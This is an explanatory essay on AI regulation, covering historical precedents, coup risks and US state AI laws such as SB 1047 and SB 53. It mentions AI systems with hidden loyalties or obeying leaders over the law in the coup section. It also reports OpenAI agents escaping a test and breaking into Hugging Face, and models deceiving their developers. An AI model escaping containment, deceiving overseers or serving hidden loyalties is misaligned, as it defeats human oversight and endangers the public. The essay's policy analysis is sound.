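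In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues studied pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there chose and paid their own private auditors, who often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a violation as compliance, and the factories reduced their pollution.

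How certifiers are assigned and paid may matter more than whether they are private. Anthropic's framework lists random assignment and payment from a common fund, but only as options. AI evaluators would still be harder to check than pollution auditors, because a second inspector can remeasure smoke, while experts disagree about how to measure a model's ability to escape control.

A single industry body could let the leading AI companies set the terms on which others compete with them, if those companies controlled its board and its voluntary standards became mandatory. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) describes a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for a standards body that would test frontier models. Others have compared it to FINRA, the private organization that regulates American stockbrokers. Sacks called the proposal a "Trojan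 horse" because he expects voluntary standards to become mandatory, according to Benzinga's *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'* (2026).

### When the state is the danger

The government can intervene in AI even without a licensing law. In 2026 the White House intervened over the release of Anthropic's Mythos model without specific authority to block it. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* explains that Anthropic could in theory have refused, but would have risked a worse relationship with the administration. Ball called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". A company in this position has no published standard to meet and no formal decision to appeal.

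Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined a more extreme danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Like Drago and Laine, they worry that AI could replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse an order. They identify three ways this could help a small group, which might consist of a head of state, military officers or executives of an AI company:

- Leaders could deploy AI systems that obey them personally instead of obeying the law.
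- Someone could build hidden loyalties into AI systems that the army or government later adopts.
- A few people could have sole access to AI far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion or cyberattack.

No coup of this kind has occurred, and nobody knows how likely one is. Regulation could make the third route easier. If a government restricted the strongest models to itself and one approved company, it would keep them from some criminals but also leave fewer people able to resist whoever controlled them.

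China's campaign against its technology companies shows how much power a state can have over large firms even without advanced AI. In November 2020, regulators halted the payments company Ant Group's stock market listing, which would have raised about $34 billion, two days before trading was due to begin. Its founder, Jack Ma, had publicly criticized financial regulators the previous month. In 2021 the authorities fined Alibaba, Ma's other company, $2.8 billion for forcing merchants to sell only on its platform, and removed the ride-hailing app Didi from app stores days after its New York listing. They also banned for-profit tutoring in school subjects, which wiped out most of the tutoring industry.

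Some of these measures probably helped the public, such as by letting merchants sell elsewhere. But no independent court, opposition party or free press could stop the government if it went too far, whereas Anthropic could sue the Pentagon and win in one of two courts. The campaign weakens the claim that governments are helpless against large companies, but it also shows that subduing companies doesn't by itself give citizens more control. Companies also kept some structural power, since officials became more conciliatory in 2022 as growth slowed and share prices fell.

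### Different dangers, different safeguards

Amodei argues that neither companies nor governments can safely have full control of very capable AI. The safeguards against each are different.

| Danger | Suitable safeguards |
|---|---|
| Large firms use rules to keep out competitors | Costs that rise with revenue, thresholds that regulators review every year, and a role for antitrust officials in writing the rules |
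| Evaluators favor the companies they examine | Random assignment, payment from a common fund and repeat tests by someone else |
| Officials punish critics or reward allies | Fixed grounds for blocking a model, equal treatment and quick appeals to a court |
| A small group uses AI to seize a state | Checks for hidden loyalties, access to the strongest models for several independent bodies, and military AI that refuses unlawful orders |

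Amodei would add a ban on using fully autonomous weapons inside the country, and a right for people facing government action to use AI as capable as the government's.

Some of these safeguards conflict. Court review restrains officials but takes time, which is dangerous if a model is already helping someone build a weapon. Anthropic's framework suggests letting an emergency order take effect at once and expire unless a court upholds it. Deciding who should have access to the strongest models is harder. Letting courts, legislators and outside researchers use them would make a secret takeover more difficult, but each additional copy gives thieves another target. Releasing open models widely would spread access further, though Amodei notes that whoever owned the most chips to run them would still hold some of the power.

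## When have societies regulated powerful industries before?

Nobody has yet tried most of these safeguards on AI, but governments have often tried to restrain other powerful industries and technologies. Governments regulated cigarettes only lightly for decades after scientists linked them to cancer, and then many restricted them heavily. A treaty ended nearly all production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-damaging chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. The most ambitious US climate bill of its time failed in 2010. In 1946, the United States and the Soviet Union failed to put atomic energy under international control, although a weaker system of inspections came later.

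| | Tobacco | Ozone | US climate bill | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who stood to lose** | Cigarette makers | CFC makers, though the largest could sell replacements | Producers and heavy users of fossil fuels | Two rival states |
| **Visibility of the harm** | Slow, one smoker at a time | A sudden "hole" over Antarctica | Gradual | Two destroyed cities |
| **Substitutes** | Few that satisfied smokers | Known on paper but costly | Available for some uses | None that deterred an enemy as well |
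| **Did the industry split?** | Only in 1996 | Yes, in 1986 | Yes | There was no private industry to split |
| **Who held the evidence** | The companies | Mostly public scientists | Mostly public scientists | Governments, in secret |
| **Enforcement** | Courts, taxes and national laws | Trade bans, with aid for poorer countries | Emission permits, never enacted | None in 1946, inspectors later |

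### Tobacco and the companies' own files

In December 1953, after researchers reported that cigarette tar caused tumors in mice, the heads of leading American tobacco companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. The next month they ran a statement in more than 400 newspapers, promising to pay for research and cooperate with health officials. Much of the research they funded was on causes of cancer other than smoking. Someone at the manufacturer Brown & Williamson wrote in a 1969 memo that "doubt is our product". The companies didn't have to prove that cigarettes were safe, because as long as people thought scientists disagreed, smokers had a reason not to quit and legislators had a reason to wait.

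Tobacco companies knew more than they admitted. Brown & Williamson's top lawyer wrote in 1963 that nicotine was addictive, yet in April 1994 seven tobacco chief executives swore to Congress that they believed it was not. Weeks later, Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco, received a box with about 4,000 pages of Brown & Williamson's papers. Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a law firm that worked for Brown & Williamson, had secretly copied thousands of the company's documents.

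Between 1954 and 1994, smokers filed roughly 800 claims against tobacco companies and collected no damages, partly because juries blamed them for choosing to smoke. From 1994, states sued to recover what they had spent on treating sick smokers, so the plaintiffs were no longer the people who had chosen to smoke. Liggett, the smallest of the major manufacturers, settled on its own with several states in 1996. Minnesota's lawsuit forced the industry to hand over more than 30 million pages of documents. In November 1998, the largest companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years and to limit their advertising. The deal also gave them some protection from competitors, because states passed laws requiring manufacturers outside it to pay into escrow accounts.

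All this came 34 years after the US Surgeon General concluded that smoking causes lung cancer. The share of American adults who smoke has fallen from 42% in 1965 to under 12%, helped by taxes and indoor smoking bans as well as the lawsuits.

The World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, which took effect in 2005, tries to keep the industry out of policymaking. Article 5.3 requires governments to protect their tobacco policies "from commercial and other vested interests". WHO's *Guidelines for implementation of Article 5.3*, which the treaty's members adopted in 2008, say officials should meet tobacco companies only when strictly necessary, do so in public where possible, and refuse the companies' offers of partnerships or draft laws. The duty covers employees of any government body that could contribute to tobacco policy, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Brief Summary of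 WHO FCTC Articles and Key Provisions of their Guidelines* (2026).

The treaty has no penalty for a government that ignores this. WHO found that early national measures were mostly general principles, and that reports of industry interference increased after countries agreed to the treaty. Part of that increase may be because more people were looking for interference.

Article 5.3 would be hard to copy for AI. Its guidelines assume an irreconcilable conflict between the industry and public health, which makes sense for tobacco because governments would like people to stop using it. Few governments want that for AI, and regulators need developers' engineers to explain how the models work. Cigarettes also have a single use and no military value. They changed so slowly that a law that came 30 years late still fitted the product. Epidemiologists could compare smokers with nonsmokers, but there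 is only one world in which to observe the effects of superintelligence. The forced release of tobacco companies' documents is a more useful precedent, because AI companies also hold test results that outsiders cannot see.

### Ozone and a company that changed sides

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs rise into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. DuPont, the largest producer, promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat. Meanwhile it warned that CFC-related industries employed more than 200,000 Americans, as Maxwell and Briscoe recount in *There's Money in the Air* (1997).

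Consumer companies began dropping CFC sprays in 1975, and the United States ended their use in 1978. This left American producers with too many factories and poor profits. In the early 1980s, scientists lowered their estimates of ozone loss, the Reagan administration showed little interest in new rules, and DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes. DuPont said in a 1986 position statement that it had wanted regulation to wait because the theory predicted only gradual damage.

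British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone over Antarctica in 1985. They had not yet proved what caused it, but the idea of a hole alarmed people in a way that a declining trend had not. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists began modeling the effects of growing CFC production and found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. That September the company endorsed international limits. Falkner (2005) writes in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* that DuPont "single-handedly destroyed" the industry's united front by doing so.

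Maxwell and Briscoe attribute much of this change to profit. DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times the price of CFCs, and few rivals had the skill to make them. But customers would not pay more unless governments restricted the cheaper product. Unlike a purely American law, an international treaty would also bind DuPont's European competitors. Customers could bear the increase because CFCs were a tiny part of a refrigerator's cost. If a $500 refrigerator contained $1 worth of CFCs, a tenfold price rise would add $9.

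In March 1988, days after a NASA-assembled panel reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs entirely. The Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer* reported that the company's chairman cited the panel's findings as the reason for the reversal. *Du Pont*, a critical account by Greenpeace, notes that the company had still been resisting effective controls earlier that month. The speed of the change supports DuPont's explanation, but the company could move quickly because it had been preparing to sell substitutes since 1986.

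The 1987 Montreal Protocol appears to have spurred research on substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals, although people often attribute its success to substitutes that were already available. Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, counted patents and scientific articles that mentioned 14 likely substitutes and compared them with those mentioning similar industrial chemicals unrelated to ozone. After countries signed the treaty, patents on the substitutes rose by about 400% relative to the comparison group, and articles by about 500%. A second method gave smaller increases of 135% and 180%. Patents rose gradually, which is evidence against the theory that companies had been hiding a finished invention. However, the treaty came soon after the discovery of the ozone hole, so some of this research might have happened without it.

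The first version of the Montreal Protocol required only a 50% cut in CFCs. Chemists had known of possible substitutes for decades, but not whether they were safe or how to use them in existing equipment. Once companies had begun solving these problems, governments found it easier to agree on a complete phase-out, which they did in London in 1990.

The treaty also made free riding expensive. Under UNEP's *Article 4*, members had to ban imports of the controlled chemicals, and later of products containing them, from countries that had not joined. Suppose a country would save $10 million a year in conversion costs by staying out but lose $30 million in refrigerator exports. It would be better off joining, even if it placed no value on protecting the ozone layer.

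Developing countries pointed out that richer countries had caused most of the ozone depletion. In 1991 the richer countries set up a fund to help developing countries comply with the Montreal Protocol, and by June 2026 the fund had approved 10,584 projects in 144 countries, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*. The treaty has halted 99% of world production of ozone-depleting chemicals, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018).

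DuPont's support had drawbacks. Falkner shows that governments relied on the chemical companies to tell them which replacements were feasible, and the companies favored close relatives of CFCs. Some of these also harmed the ozone layer, and others turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. But DuPont did not get everything it wanted. Congress taxed its windfall profits, and electronics manufacturers found ways to clean circuit boards without buying its chemicals.

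Fewer than six companies dominated CFC production, an encouraging similarity to frontier AI. But a refrigerator works about as well with a different coolant, while a developer barred from building a more capable model may have nothing equivalent to sell. Specialized systems could replace general ones for some tasks, such as predicting the shapes of proteins, but not all. Armies also didn't need CFCs to keep up with rivals, as they may with AI. Border controls are harder to apply to AI because a model can be sent as a file, whereas customs officers could inspect chemicals and refrigerators.

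If governments instead required safety features that only some developers could supply, those developers might support the rule, as DuPont did, but the rule could also shut out their competitors.

### The climate bill that failed

The Waxman–Markey bill would have capped US greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits to emit. It passed the House of Representatives in June 2009 by 219 votes to 212. Senate leaders gave up on their version in July 2010.

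Companies spent over $700 million lobbying on the bill, about 14% of all federal lobbying at the time, according to the economist Kyle Meng in *Political lobbying and climate policy*. In 2019, Meng and fellow economist Ashwin Rode estimated how much difference the lobbying made. They began with a betting market, as Gabbatiss (2019) describes in *Lobbying against key US climate regulation ‘cost society $60bn’, study finds*. If a contract pays $1 when a bill passes and sells for 40 cents, traders think the chance of passage is about 40%.

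Meng and Rode compared these odds with the share prices of companies that lobbied. For example, if a company's shares tended to fall by 0.3% when the odds rose by 10 percentage points, investors expected the bill to reduce its value by about 3%. This let them identify winners and losers without relying on companies' public statements.

They then compared each company's expected gain or loss with its lobbying spending, using a model in which companies spend more only if the expected benefit at least covers the cost. For example, a company that would lose $100 million if the bill passed would spend another $1 million only if it expected that to lower the bill's chance of passing by at least one percentage point. A company's spending therefore shows how effective it thinks lobbying is.

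Lobbying by companies likely to lose from the Waxman–Markey bill, including Marathon Oil, Ford and Walmart, seemed to have more effect per dollar than lobbying by likely winners, such as General Electric. In the model from EPIC's *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*, the bill had a 55% chance of passing without lobbying and a 42% chance with it. Multiplying this 13-percentage-point difference by the bill's estimated global benefit of $467 billion gives an expected loss of about $60 billion.

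The bill had a 45% chance of failing even without lobbying, so the estimate doesn't mean that lobbying killed it. The chance that lobbying made the difference is 13 out of 58, or about 22%, assuming lobbying never saved the bill when it would otherwise have failed.

One weakness is that few people traded in the betting market, as Meng (2014) acknowledged in *Forecasting the Cost to Firms of Climate Policy using Prediction Markets*, though his checks suggested that this did not greatly distort his results. In that paper, lobbying was equally effective for winners and losers. The 2019 result depends on losers being more effective, since the winners spent at least as much. Meng and Rode could not explain the difference with the data they had. The estimate is a good reason to think that lobbying mattered, but the 13-point figure is much less certain than it looks.

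Other explanations concern the Senate and the parties. *Naming the Problem* (Skocpol, 2013) stresses that the bill needed 60 votes in the Senate and that Democrats from coal and oil states were reluctant. Republicans who had once backed similar bills also abandoned this one as their party moved right. Supporters had focused on bargaining with corporations and had little organization outside Washington. The same Congress passed health reform with help from a much broader campaign. Grist's *What Theda Skocpol gets right about the cap and trade fight* cautions that if the recession had come at another time, the bill might have passed and everyone would be praising the insider strategy.

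A split in industry was evidently not enough to pass a carbon cap. In the ozone case, the company that changed sides dominated its market, and customers could absorb the cost. Energy is a general-purpose input, so airplane makers and shops opposed a carbon cap along with oil companies. AI is becoming a general-purpose input too. A rule that raised the price of using AI could unite thousands of businesses against it, whereas a rule for a few frontier developers would affect far fewer.

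Climate policy also had advantages that AI policy lacks. Scientists could measure rising temperatures, and the cap would have tightened over four decades, whereas AI companies release new models every few months. Free permits could also reduce companies' losses. Meng and Rode calculated that giving more of them to likely opponents would have improved the bill's chances of passing, although some supporters would have seen this as paying polluters.

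### The Baruch Plan and the inspectors who came later

In March 1946, an expert group that included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous nuclear facility. The group thought inspections alone would not be enough. Bernard Baruch, the financier who represented the United States in the talks, added conditions before presenting the plan to the United Nations that June. Under these conditions, no country could veto punishment for a violation, and a survey of Soviet resources would come first, while the United States still had its bombs.

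The Soviet Union proposed the reverse order. All countries would destroy their atomic weapons within three months, and each would punish violations under its own laws. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

This was a commitment problem, because whichever side moved first would have had to trust the other to follow. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, conclude that the plan had several sufficient causes of failure, and that better negotiators would probably not have saved it. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would also have shown it which Soviet sites to bomb. Stalin had already committed to building a bomb. Many American officials thought their monopoly would last for years, even though two senior science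 advisers had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The two countries' arsenals grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

Los Alamos National Laboratory describes later nuclear safeguards as a legacy of the Baruch Plan. The International Atomic Energy Agency began work in 1957, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, gave it a much larger role. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to build them and agreed to inspections. In return, they got access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the five recognized nuclear powers to negotiate on disarmament. The bargain was less ambitious than Baruch's because the nuclear powers could keep their weapons.

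Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that no nuclear material has gone missing. They treat 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, so they know how large a discrepancy matters. After the 1991 Gulf War, they learned that Iraq had run a secret weapons program outside the sites it had declared. The agency responded with a stronger agreement that gives inspectors wider access, though countries can decline to sign it. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

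Nine countries have nuclear weapons today. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 might have them by the 1970s. Inspections helped limit the spread, and so did American promises to defend allies such as Japan and West Germany, which then had less need for bombs of their own.

Nuclear weapons are the closest of the four analogies to AI in military value, but AI looks harder to control in other ways. Zaidi and Dafoe note that private companies develop it, that it is already useful across the economy, and that more countries and firms can enter the field. A state that can survive an attack and retaliate gains little from more bombs, but AI has no obvious point at which more capability stops being useful. Its dangers are also harder to picture than a nuclear explosion. Inspectors can weigh plutonium, but AI companies have not agreed on how to measure a model's capability. Advanced chips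 are probably the nearest equivalent to plutonium, and governments could try to count them.

### Do disasters make regulation possible?

In an essay discussing competition between the United States and China, Chatham House argues that binding global rules on AI may become feasible only after a crisis. It cites the nuclear safety rules that followed the 1986 Chernobyl accident and the bank regulations that followed the 2008 financial crash. The ozone hole is another example, although it was a discovery rather than a disaster.

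A disaster is neither necessary nor sufficient for regulation. Cigarettes killed hundreds of thousands of Americans a year without any single day's deaths standing out, and governments eventually acted. The Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy failed even though people everywhere knew what had happened to Hiroshima.

Sometimes societies respond weakly or very late. In October 1924, five workers at a New Jersey refinery died of poisoning from tetraethyl lead, a new gasoline additive. Several places banned leaded gasoline, and its makers suspended sales the next year. A committee appointed by the Surgeon General then found no good grounds for a ban, and sales resumed in 1926. Over the following decades, scientists paid by the industry did most of the research. The United States began phasing out leaded gasoline in the 1970s but did not ban it for road vehicles until 1996.

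More recent disasters have had similar results. The Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, killing 11 people and causing an enormous spill. The government issued its main rule on preventing such blowouts six years later and relaxed it in 2019. After the heat waves and Hurricane Sandy in 2012, some environmentalists expected Congress to take up climate change again. Skocpol correctly doubted it. Congress did not pass a major climate law for another decade, and the one it passed relied mainly on subsidies instead of a cap.

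Governments may also act quickly but choose ineffective measures. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US government began collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. In 2014 a federal privacy board reported that it could not find a single case in which the program had made a concrete difference to a terrorism investigation. The attacks had made it easier to expand state power, whether or not a particular expansion made anyone safer. A disaster involving AI could likewise lead governments to take emergency powers over the technology and keep them after the emergency ends.

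Preparation explains some of the difference between good and bad responses. Governments had agreed on a general treaty to protect the ozone layer in March 1985, two months before scientists reported the ozone hole, so diplomats already had a forum for negotiating limits. In 1962, news that the drug thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in Europe revived a US drug bill that Senator Estes Kefauver had been promoting, partly because of high drug prices. The resulting law required companies to prove that new drugs worked, even though thalidomide's problem was safety, because Congress passed the bill that was ready rather than one written for the disaster.

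Waiting for a disaster before regulating could be a much worse strategy for AI than for an industry like oil. A developer can deploy a faulty model to millions of users at once, whereas oil companies could not drill thousands of copies of a faulty well overnight. If the first major AI disaster involved a system that people could no longer control, they might be unable to regulate AI afterward.

### The danger of choosing only successes

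Historians of regulation usually start with a law and look back for its cause, which makes disasters seem more likely to lead to regulation than they are. Imagine 200 industries, half of which suffer a disaster. Fifteen of those 100 get strong rules, and so do five of the 100 without a disaster. Someone who studied only the 20 industries with strong rules would find that 75% of them had suffered a disaster. A disaster triples the chance of strong rules in this example, from 5% to 15%, but 85% of the industries that suffered one got none.

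The same mistake can affect judgments about companies. DuPont's change of position is famous because the treaty succeeded. General Electric also stood to gain from a climate law, but the law didn't pass, and few people cite the company as proof that corporate support gets regulation passed.

The comparison should also include cases where people regulated a danger that turned out to be small. In 1974, biologists paused some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and the US government issued strict guidelines in 1976. It relaxed them within a few years, as experience suggested that most of the work was safer than scientists had feared. The pause did little harm because it was short and the rules were easy to change. A permanent ban would have delayed synthetic insulin, which reached patients in 1982.

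The four cases differ in too many ways to show how much each factor in the comparison matters. Zaidi and Dafoe recommend studying the decisions within a case instead of relying on its outcome, since one large shock could have changed that outcome. For instance, DuPont's calculations in 1986 show why a dominant company might want a binding treaty, and they would show this even if the Montreal talks had collapsed.

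## What happened when US states and Congress tried to regulate AI?

Zaidi and Dafoe advise studying the decisions made within a case. California suits this approach because its legislative records show how a strict AI safety bill gave way to a much milder law within a year. New York and Illinois followed with similar laws, while Colorado passed a different kind of law and then replaced it. The White House and much of the industry wanted the federal government to override all of these state laws.

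### California's two attempts

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of computing power to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, follow it and be able to shut their models down. thezvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, summed up most of these requirements as having a policy, disclosing it and sticking to it. But the bill would also have banned releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", so a developer could have followed its own policy and still broken the law. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined critical harm to include mass casualties from a biological weapon and cyberattacks causing $500 million in damage.

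Elon Musk, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen's venture capital firm opposed it. Eight Democratic members of Congress from California, including Zoe Lofgren and Scott Peters, asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it. Anthropic requested amendments, got many of them, and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

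Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. He wrote that it could give the public a "false sense of security" because it covered only large and expensive models, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). He argued that smaller specialized models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill's rules did not depend on whether a model was used for risky purposes. He did not accept OpenAI's argument that regulation should be left to Congress, and said California might well have to act alone.

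Newsom asked a group of experts for recommendations, and Wiener wrote a new bill, SB 53, based on their report. Newsom signed it exactly one year after the veto, saying that it protected communities while letting the industry thrive.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| **Threshold** | More than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training costs | More than 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for developers earning over $500 million a year |
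| **Main duties** | Follow a safety plan, be able to shut models down, hire an outside auditor every year | Publish and follow a safety framework, and publish a report on each new model |
| **Dangerous models** | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban on release |
| **Incident reports** | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| **Liability** | The attorney general could sue over harm or an imminent threat | The attorney general can sue over missing or false disclosures, or a developer's failure to follow its own framework |
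| **Maximum penalty** | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, then 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |
| **Whistleblowers** | Protected employees of developers and their contractors | Protects only developers' employees who work on serious safety risks |

Newsom's stated objection to SB 1047 doesn't explain why he signed SB 53. The new law uses the same computing threshold and adds one for revenue, so it leaves out even more of the small models he had worried about. The laws differ most clearly in what they require of the developers they cover. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the developer of a model that cost $500 million to train could have faced penalties under SB 1047 of up to $50 million for a first violation and $150 million for another. The maximum under SB 53 is $1 million, about what Anthropic was earning every eight minutes by August 2026.

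Unlike a voluntary policy, SB 53 makes it illegal for a developer to ignore its published safety framework or lie about catastrophic risk. But the developer writes the framework itself, and can weaken it as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company could drop a promise to pause, as Anthropic did in February 2026, without violating SB 53.

### How SB 53 shrank

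*SB 53* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025) lists the changes legislators made during the summer "to address opposition concerns". They dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and took away the attorney general's power to update the definition of a covered developer. Developers no longer had to publish risk assessments of models they used only internally, but still had to send the state confidential summaries.

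Another change narrowed the incidents that developers must report. Under the final text, losing control of a model counts as a "critical safety incident" only if someone dies or gets hurt. When OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, no injuries were reported. OpenAI would have had to report the escape only if it fitted a separate category, for models that deceive their developers in ways that show a much greater risk of catastrophe. SB 1047 would have covered a model acting on its own in a way that demonstrably made critical harm more likely, which fits the escape better. OpenAI disclosed the incident anyway, but a company that wanted to keep a similar escape quiet might not have to report it.

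After these cuts, two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, still opposed the bill. Three other business associations, including the California Chamber of Commerce, wanted further amendments. The committee noted that some groups might not have had time to respond to the latest changes. Labor unions, civil society groups and Anthropic supported the bill. The state senate had passed an early version 37–0 before Wiener added the safety frameworks. The committee approved a version with the frameworks 10–0.

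### New York and Illinois follow

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Its Assembly sponsor was Alex Bores, who later ran for Congress. Legislators had removed outside audits and whistleblower protections from an earlier draft, but the bill still banned the release of models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

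Governor Kathy Hochul held the bill until December. More than 150 parents wrote to ask her to sign it unchanged, while technology companies wanted her to weaken or veto it. She signed it after legislators promised to pass amendments that would bring it much closer to California's SB 53. The amendments removed the ban on release, set the revenue threshold at $500 million, and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. Developers must still report incidents within 72 hours, much sooner than California requires, and the state is creating an office to oversee them. Hochul presented the result as a shared benchmark for two leading technology states while the federal government lagged behind.

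Illinois lawmakers passed a frontier safety bill, SB 315, in May 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, grouped it with the California and New York laws as a source of rules on transparency, auditing and whistleblowers. The auditing rules presumably came from Illinois, since California and New York had both dropped audit requirements less than a year before the Illinois bill passed.

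### Colorado starts over

Colorado's AI Act, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, regulated AI's role in decisions about people rather than catastrophic risk. Companies that used AI to help decide who got a job, a loan or an apartment would have had to assess their systems' effects and take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. When he signed it, Polis said he had reservations and wanted legislators to improve it. They failed to agree on how, and in August 2025 they postponed the start date from February to June 2026.

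Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department then challenged the law in court. No judge had ruled by May 14, 2026, when Polis signed a replacement that relies on telling people about the use of AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, complained that the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

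The lawsuits probably made legislators more eager to settle, but they can't be the whole explanation, because the governor had wanted changes for two years. Colorado had also placed heavy demands on companies that only buy AI software. Banks and hospitals can be much more familiar opponents in a state capitol than AI laboratories, and there are many more of them.

### Pressure or sound objections?

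Legislators weakened all these bills, but the causes are clearer for some changes than for others.

| Change | Documented demand |
|---|---|
| SB 1047: no new state agency, and fewer lawsuits before any harm occurs | Anthropic asked for both in a July 2024 letter, and Wiener said the amendments addressed its core concerns |
| SB 1047: people who modify a model cheaply do not count as its developers | Startups and supporters of open models feared liability for small changes |
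| SB 53: first revenue threshold of $100 million | The Assembly committee wanted to avoid overburdening startups |
| SB 53: the state may designate federal rules that developers can follow instead | OpenAI asked Newsom in August 2025 to accept federal safety agreements as compliance |
| SB 53: no audits, a higher revenue threshold and lower fines | The committee cited "opposition concerns" without saying whose |
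| RAISE Act: rewritten to resemble SB 53 | Hochul wanted it, and industry groups had objected to the stricter version |

Some of these objections were sound. An early version of SB 1047 required "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe, and nobody could be sure what a court would accept. Legislators changed the standard to "reasonable care", which thezvi's *Guide to SB 1047* pointed out is the usual one in negligence cases. Exempting small firms also makes sense, because a fixed compliance cost takes up a larger share of a small firm's budget. A state agency that approved powerful models might have struggled to hire people who understood them.

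Critics' argument about open models was partly right. The bill required developers to shut down only the copies they controlled, so the objection that they could not shut down a model the public had already downloaded did not apply. But developers also had to take reasonable care that other people's modified versions would not cause a catastrophe. That would have been much harder for a company that released its models openly, like Meta, than for one that kept its models on its own servers.

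Federal responsibility is a weaker reason for cutting a state bill. Biological weapons and cyberattacks are national concerns, and a model can't have different safeguards in Sacramento and Chicago. In *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*, Thierer cites his own articles urging Congress to stop any single state from dictating national policy. But Congress had passed no comparable law when Newsom received SB 1047, and it still hasn't. An executive who wanted federal rules to take precedence could accept a state law that expires when those rules take effect.

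None of this explains why the maximum fine in SB 53 fell by 90%. A lower fine doesn't make a duty clearer, and a company with over $500 million in revenue can afford $10 million. Lawmakers could also have protected startups while still protecting contractors at large laboratories from retaliation. Audits might have been premature in 2025, when few people were qualified to do them, but the bill wouldn't have required them until 2030. Newsom's own experts had described outside evaluations as a useful source of transparency. These cuts look more like concessions to the industry than improvements.

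Wiener also had a reason to make concessions without new pressure. Newsom had vetoed one of his bills, and a second veto would have left California with neither bill. A legislator in that position may remove a clause before anyone asks for its removal, so a list of documented demands will tend to understate the industry's influence. The list will also miss cases in which legislators changed their minds because the critics were right.

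### Why Congress left state laws alone

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Center for American Progress (2025) explained that such a moratorium pauses state laws without requiring a federal standard to replace them. Forty attorneys general from both parties objected, as did 17 Republican governors and a bipartisan group of 260 state legislators from across the country.

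Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, agreed to a five-year version of the moratorium and then withdrew her support because she thought it left children and musicians unprotected. Tennessee had recently passed a law against AI imitations of singers' voices. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

The vote makes the opposition look stronger than it was. Once the compromise had collapsed, even Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main sponsor, voted to remove it. In March 2026 Blackburn herself released a draft that would override some state AI laws, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. The plan senators rejected in 2025 took power from the states and offered little in return.

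Republican leaders tried again that autumn, hoping to add preemption to the annual defense bill. Whitford (2025) reports in *Year-end AI law preemption push faces bipartisan opposition from states* that state legislators from both parties quickly objected. James Maroney, a Democratic state senator from Connecticut, told her that preemption without a federal standard would be "legislative malpractice". The attempt failed in December.

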